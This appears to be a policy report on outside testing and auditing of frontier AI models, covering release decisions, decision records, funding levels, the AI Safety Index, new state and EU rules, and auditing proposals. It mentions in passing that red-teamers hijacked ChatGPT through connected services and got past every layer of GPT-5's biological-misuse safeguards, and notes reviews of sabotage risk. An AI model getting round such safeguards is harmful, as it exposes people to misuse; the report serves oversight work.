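### Do outside findings only confirm decisions?

A sceptic could say that outside findings mostly confirm what a company has already decided. METR agreed with the developer's overall conclusion on GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI released gpt-oss after its review. No outsider is publicly known to have stopped a planned release in any of these cases.

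However, agreement with the company is weak evidence that the tests were useless. If the models were below the thresholds, competent testers would have agreed with the company. Agreement may also be less common than the public record suggests, because companies can block some unfavourable reports and may drop a model before anyone outside hears of it.

Outsiders have changed safeguards more visibly. Before GPT-5 launched, two groups spent two weeks looking for ways to hijack ChatGPT through the outside services it connects to. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI says it changed its safeguards in response before release and planned further work on other risks.

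Serious findings did not always delay a launch. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way past every layer of GPT-5's protection against biological misuse, and OpenAI was still fixing the problem when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. Another tester, FAR.AI, found several partial weaknesses in 80 hours of work, and OpenAI planned to strengthen the system after release.

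External findings affect how companies release a model but, on the public evidence, rarely whether they release it. Fixing a faulty filter might take days and leave the launch date unchanged. A finding that the model is too dangerous to release could cost the company months of revenue, so the evidence has to be much stronger to change the decision, and it is harder to produce in the few weeks before launch.

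### A model decision record

A company can keep a short decision record for each major finding, including what it had planned to do before it received the finding. The table uses ChatGPT Agent as an example and shows what the company would need to add to the information already public.

| Field | What to record | Example: ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The result, who produced it, and which version they tested | Seven experts reported average success of about 7.7 out of 10 with a version that answered any request |
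| Confidence | The range of uncertainty and the main weakness | A small panel; no definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices |
| Threshold | The limit set before the test, and what happens if the result is unclear | Meaningful help for a novice in causing severe biological harm; add the score that would trigger action |
| Action | The plan before the finding and the decision after it | OpenAI treated the agent as "High" and added safeguards; add the earlier plan |
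| Owner | The person who must act and the person who approves | The Safety Advisory Group recommended the rating; add both names |
| Date | When the finding arrived, when the company decided, and when it will look again | Launch in July 2025; add all three dates |
| Public trace | Where readers can find the finding and the decision | The system card; add a link to the experts' full ratings, with dangerous details removed |

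The company should record the threshold and the original plan before the tests start, and save a dated copy that nobody can change. Otherwise, staff may later remember the plan as whatever the company ended up doing. The record should go to the board committee before the launch, so that it can ask about a missing result while it can still delay the model.

The company may have to keep some of the record confidential, such as the details of a weakness that attackers could use, but it can still publish the date, the kind of finding and whether the finding changed the plan. If a finding arrived after the decision, the company should record that too, so that it cannot claim the finding supported the release.

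## Judging whether a programme works

A company with good decision records can judge its own research programme. Journalists, regulators and donors have to rely on what the company and its researchers publish. Five questions cover most of what they need to know:

| Question | Public evidence | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company choose the topic before the harm appeared? | The date of the call, compared with lawsuits, incident reports and news coverage | Earlier warnings inside the company |
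| Did the researchers publish unfavourable results? | A list of funded projects, compared with the papers that appeared | Projects the company dropped and reports it blocked |
| Can anyone trace a decision to a finding? | System cards, replies to reviewers, revised reports | What the company had planned to do anyway |
| Did the findings arrive in time? | Dates of reports and launches | When staff saw the results and when they decided |
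| Is the spending proportionate? | Announced budgets and reported revenue | Testing fees, credits and staff time |

Evaluators should start with publication, because if a company can keep bad results private, readers can't assume the published ones are typical. If the company names the projects it funds, outsiders can easily check for missing results by listing the projects with their due dates and looking for each study a year after it was due. Without the names, they can't know whether any unpublished studies exist.

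Adding the answers up into a score would be misleading, because a programme that started late can still help people, and one that chose its topic early may deliver its findings too late to inform the launch. It also helps to distinguish "no" from "not known" and to ask who could supply the missing answer. A company has good reasons to keep the details of a security flaw secret, but few to withhold the names of its grantees.

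### Two programmes compared

OpenAI's mental health grants and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are both old enough to judge, at least in part.

| Question | OpenAI's mental health grants | METR's reviews for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Topic before harm? | No. The call came more than two years after the first documented case | Partly. METR reviewed sabotage risk in 2025, before the break-ins of 2026, which were a somewhat different danger |
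| Unfavourable results published? | Not known | Yes. METR published its objections |
| Decision traced to a finding? | Not known | Partly. Anthropic revised its reports, but there is no known change to a model or release |
| Findings in time? | Too late for the October 2025 changes to ChatGPT; not known for later ones | Too late for the models under review, but possibly in time for later ones |
| Spending proportionate? | Up to $2 million; the amount paid out is not known | Not known. METR takes no fee, and Anthropic's own costs are not public |

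OpenAI reported in January 2026 that it had notified the applicants it was funding, but its update doesn't appear to name them. OpenAI could fill in much of the first column by publishing the recipients' names, the funding amounts and when it expects results.

The budget was small compared with the number of applications, but OpenAI might still have been right to reject most of them, since many may have proposed similar work.

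METR's reviews rate higher mainly because METR could publish its disagreements with Anthropic. That doesn't make Anthropic's programmes better in general. Anthropic's wellbeing grants came later than OpenAI's mental health grants, measured against the same first case. OpenAI's gpt-oss review was also better timed than METR's reviews for Anthropic because its recommendations arrived before the release, and OpenAI acted on half of them.

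### What $5 million amounts to

OpenAI's fund for research on teenagers is worth $5 million. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the fund equals about 0.007% of that revenue.

One fund is only part of what OpenAI spends on outside research. Its other announced commitments include:

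- $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute;
- $2 million for the mental health grants;
- $2 million for the research network on AI and children;
- $1 million for outside work on public policy, plus up to $1 million in credits, which OpenAI offered after more than 400 people and organisations responded to its call.

Together with the teenage fund, the cash comes to $17.5 million, or 0.025% of the reported revenue. The largest item, OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, is also the most independent. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said its money would not influence how the project chose its grantees. A separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the grant.

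The true total is certainly higher, because companies rarely put a price on other kinds of support. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) gives no budget for OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, which includes a workspace in Berkeley. If each fellow costs about as much as one of Anthropic's, 20 fellows would cost $2.5 million, more than all the mental health grants combined. The total also leaves out OpenAI's share of the AI Safety Fund, its payments to outside testers, and the computing and staff time it provides to embedded assessors.

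Some announced figures may overstate what a programme costs its funder. A company that promises "up to" $2 million may spend less, and computing credits cost it less than customers would pay for them.

Revenue shows what a company could afford but not how much research it needs. Its grants can also be compared with its other research costs. ITPro reports that some OpenAI researchers use more than $7,000 worth of AI tokens a day. At that rate, one researcher's tokens would cost as much as the largest mental health grant after about two weeks.

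The most useful comparison is between the money a company offers and the budget of a study that could settle its question, so anyone judging a programme should ask for that budget. OpenAI invites proposals on teenagers from any country and asks how effects differ by age, culture, language and income. If every award were the maximum of $1 million, the fund would pay for five studies, which could not cover all of that. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling in novices' success might cost about $8 million, more than the whole fund.

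### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its latest grades are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Staff collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June, and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged their grades.

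Anthropic scored highest in the index, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. The index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is probably correct, because 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

Outside testing falls under risk assessment, and support for outside research falls under existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks. The table gives the grades for both areas and some of the evidence the experts saw.

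| Company | Risk assessment | Outside testing of the leading model before release | Existential safety | Support for outside research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | UK AI Security Institute | D+ | Fellowships, mentoring, credits |
| OpenAI | C+ | US and UK government institutes, Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and others | D+ | Mentoring, the Alignment Project, credits |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | D | Mentoring, a research fund |
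| Meta | D+ | Eight organisations, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | F | Early access for evaluators |
| xAI | D- | Not specified | F | None found |
| Z.ai | F | None commissioned | F | Open-weight models |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | No public mention | F | Open-weight models |

The experts found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that none had run a human uplift trial on the model being examined. They also criticised the testing that was done, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their testers and other companies disclose little about how free testers are to publish.

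The index is a good starting point for finding out who tested what, but its grades are a poor measure of outside research. It has no separate grade for outside testing or outside research. Anthropic named one outside tester for its leading model and OpenAI named several, yet both received a C+ for risk assessment, which also covers internal tests and bug bounties. The experts could weight these kinds of testing however they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much outside testing counted.

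The evidence also has gaps. The index found no independent review of any company's safety tests, but it covered only each company's leading model. It therefore missed METR's 2025 review for Anthropic and the review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Its entry on OpenAI's support for outside research omits the fellowship the company had announced in April. For Google DeepMind, it cites a fund of $5–15 million a year, based on a third-party website.

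The index contradicts itself in one place. According to the text, only OpenAI disclosed whether outside testing took place before or after broad internal use, and its testing came after. But according to the evidence sheet, Meta completed its outside tests before broad internal use, which is better practice and should have counted in Meta's favour.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims. The indicators also reflect the institute's priorities. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Readers who disagree with the prohibition can still use the evidence sheets, which are more informative than the grades.

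### What the rules require

The index also summarises new legal duties on outside assessment. These duties mainly cover checks on models and companies, and none requires a company to fund research into new risks.

| Rule | Duty on outside assessment | Does it reach new risks? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators assess the model for systemic risk, with two exceptions | Partly, through open-ended testing |
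| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish how far third parties took part in assessing catastrophic risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same disclosure as in California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same disclosure, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | No. The audit covers compliance with existing duties |
| White House accord | A voluntary promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Only if the company allows it |

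The EU code has the most demanding rules on access. Companies that sign it must give evaluators adequate time, computing power and information. Adequate access may include the model's internal workings, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission. Because the code calls for open-ended testing, evaluators may find dangers that nobody listed in advance. But they are testing a particular model, so they are unlikely to find a harm that takes years to develop in users.

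A company can skip the outside evaluation if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are scarce. Regulators could limit its use by asking which organisations the company approached, when, and on what terms.

California and New York require disclosure but do not require companies to use outside evaluators, so a company could comply by reporting that no third party took part. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

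Illinois goes further and will require large developers to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive unredacted copies of everything the developer has published under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

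These protections are strong, but the auditor only has to decide whether the developer substantially met its duties under the law, which centre on its own safety framework. If that framework has no threshold for emotional dependence, for example, the company could pass every audit while its chatbot made more and more people dependent. Someone else has to find out whether the company's rules cover the right dangers.

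The White House accord is the least specific. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a list of voluntary steps, including monitoring what AI systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. An outside auditor or evaluator is supposed to assess safety practices.

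The blogger thezvi thinks OpenAI's four embedded assessments plausibly satisfy the accord. If he is right, a company can satisfy it while choosing most of what the evaluators see. But companies can also use the accord to justify more ambitious work. When OpenAI announced the assessments, it said that access to internal systems would help assessors find failures OpenAI had not anticipated.

### Proposals for auditing

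Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to check AI companies much as accountants check financial statements. Auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare what it does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

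The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Many safety frameworks leave out social effects, which would also be the hardest to audit because there is little agreement yet on good practice.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, with level 1 as the starting point for all developers of the most capable AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge particular systems. At level 2, they see more confidential material, depend less on the company's word and consider risks across the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

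Each audit would state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would expire when those conditions changed. A review of a chatbot's safeguards, for example, should lapse if the company replaces the filter that the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues also propose accrediting auditors and creating an oversight body modelled on the American board that supervises auditors of public companies.

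An auditor with access to internal records could answer several of the questions that outsiders can't, such as which research reports a company had blocked, whether staff had seen a finding before a launch, and what they had planned to do before seeing it. Regulators or company boards could ask for these checks without waiting for new auditing techniques.

One objection to auditing concerns its cost and who should pay. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues that evaluators need "a viable business model". An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy, while one funded by donors depends on their continued interest. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. One option would be to charge large developers a levy and have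 an independent body use the money to assign auditors. Requiring audits only of large developers, as Illinois does, also protects small companies from a cost they may be unable to afford.

Companies also worry about their secrets, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under strict confidentiality, and having AI systems summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. Relying on AI in this way is risky at present. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, wrote afterwards that the AI agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. Auditors who received only a summary could not check it against the original records, as his team could.

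The tests also have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University and co-wrote the auditing proposal, said that broader evaluations, such as those of many agents working together, add more sources of variation. An auditor can still check plain facts, such as whether a monitor was running or whether the company followed its release procedure, but the tests do not provide enough evidence to certify that a model is "safe".

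Finally, there are not enough auditors. If governments require audits faster than qualified people become available, companies may hire firms that can complete a checklist but not test a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations with different skills, such as a biosecurity group and a cybersecurity firm, work together on an audit. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. Developers covered by the Illinois law have until 2028 to find auditors, and could use 2027 for trial audits.
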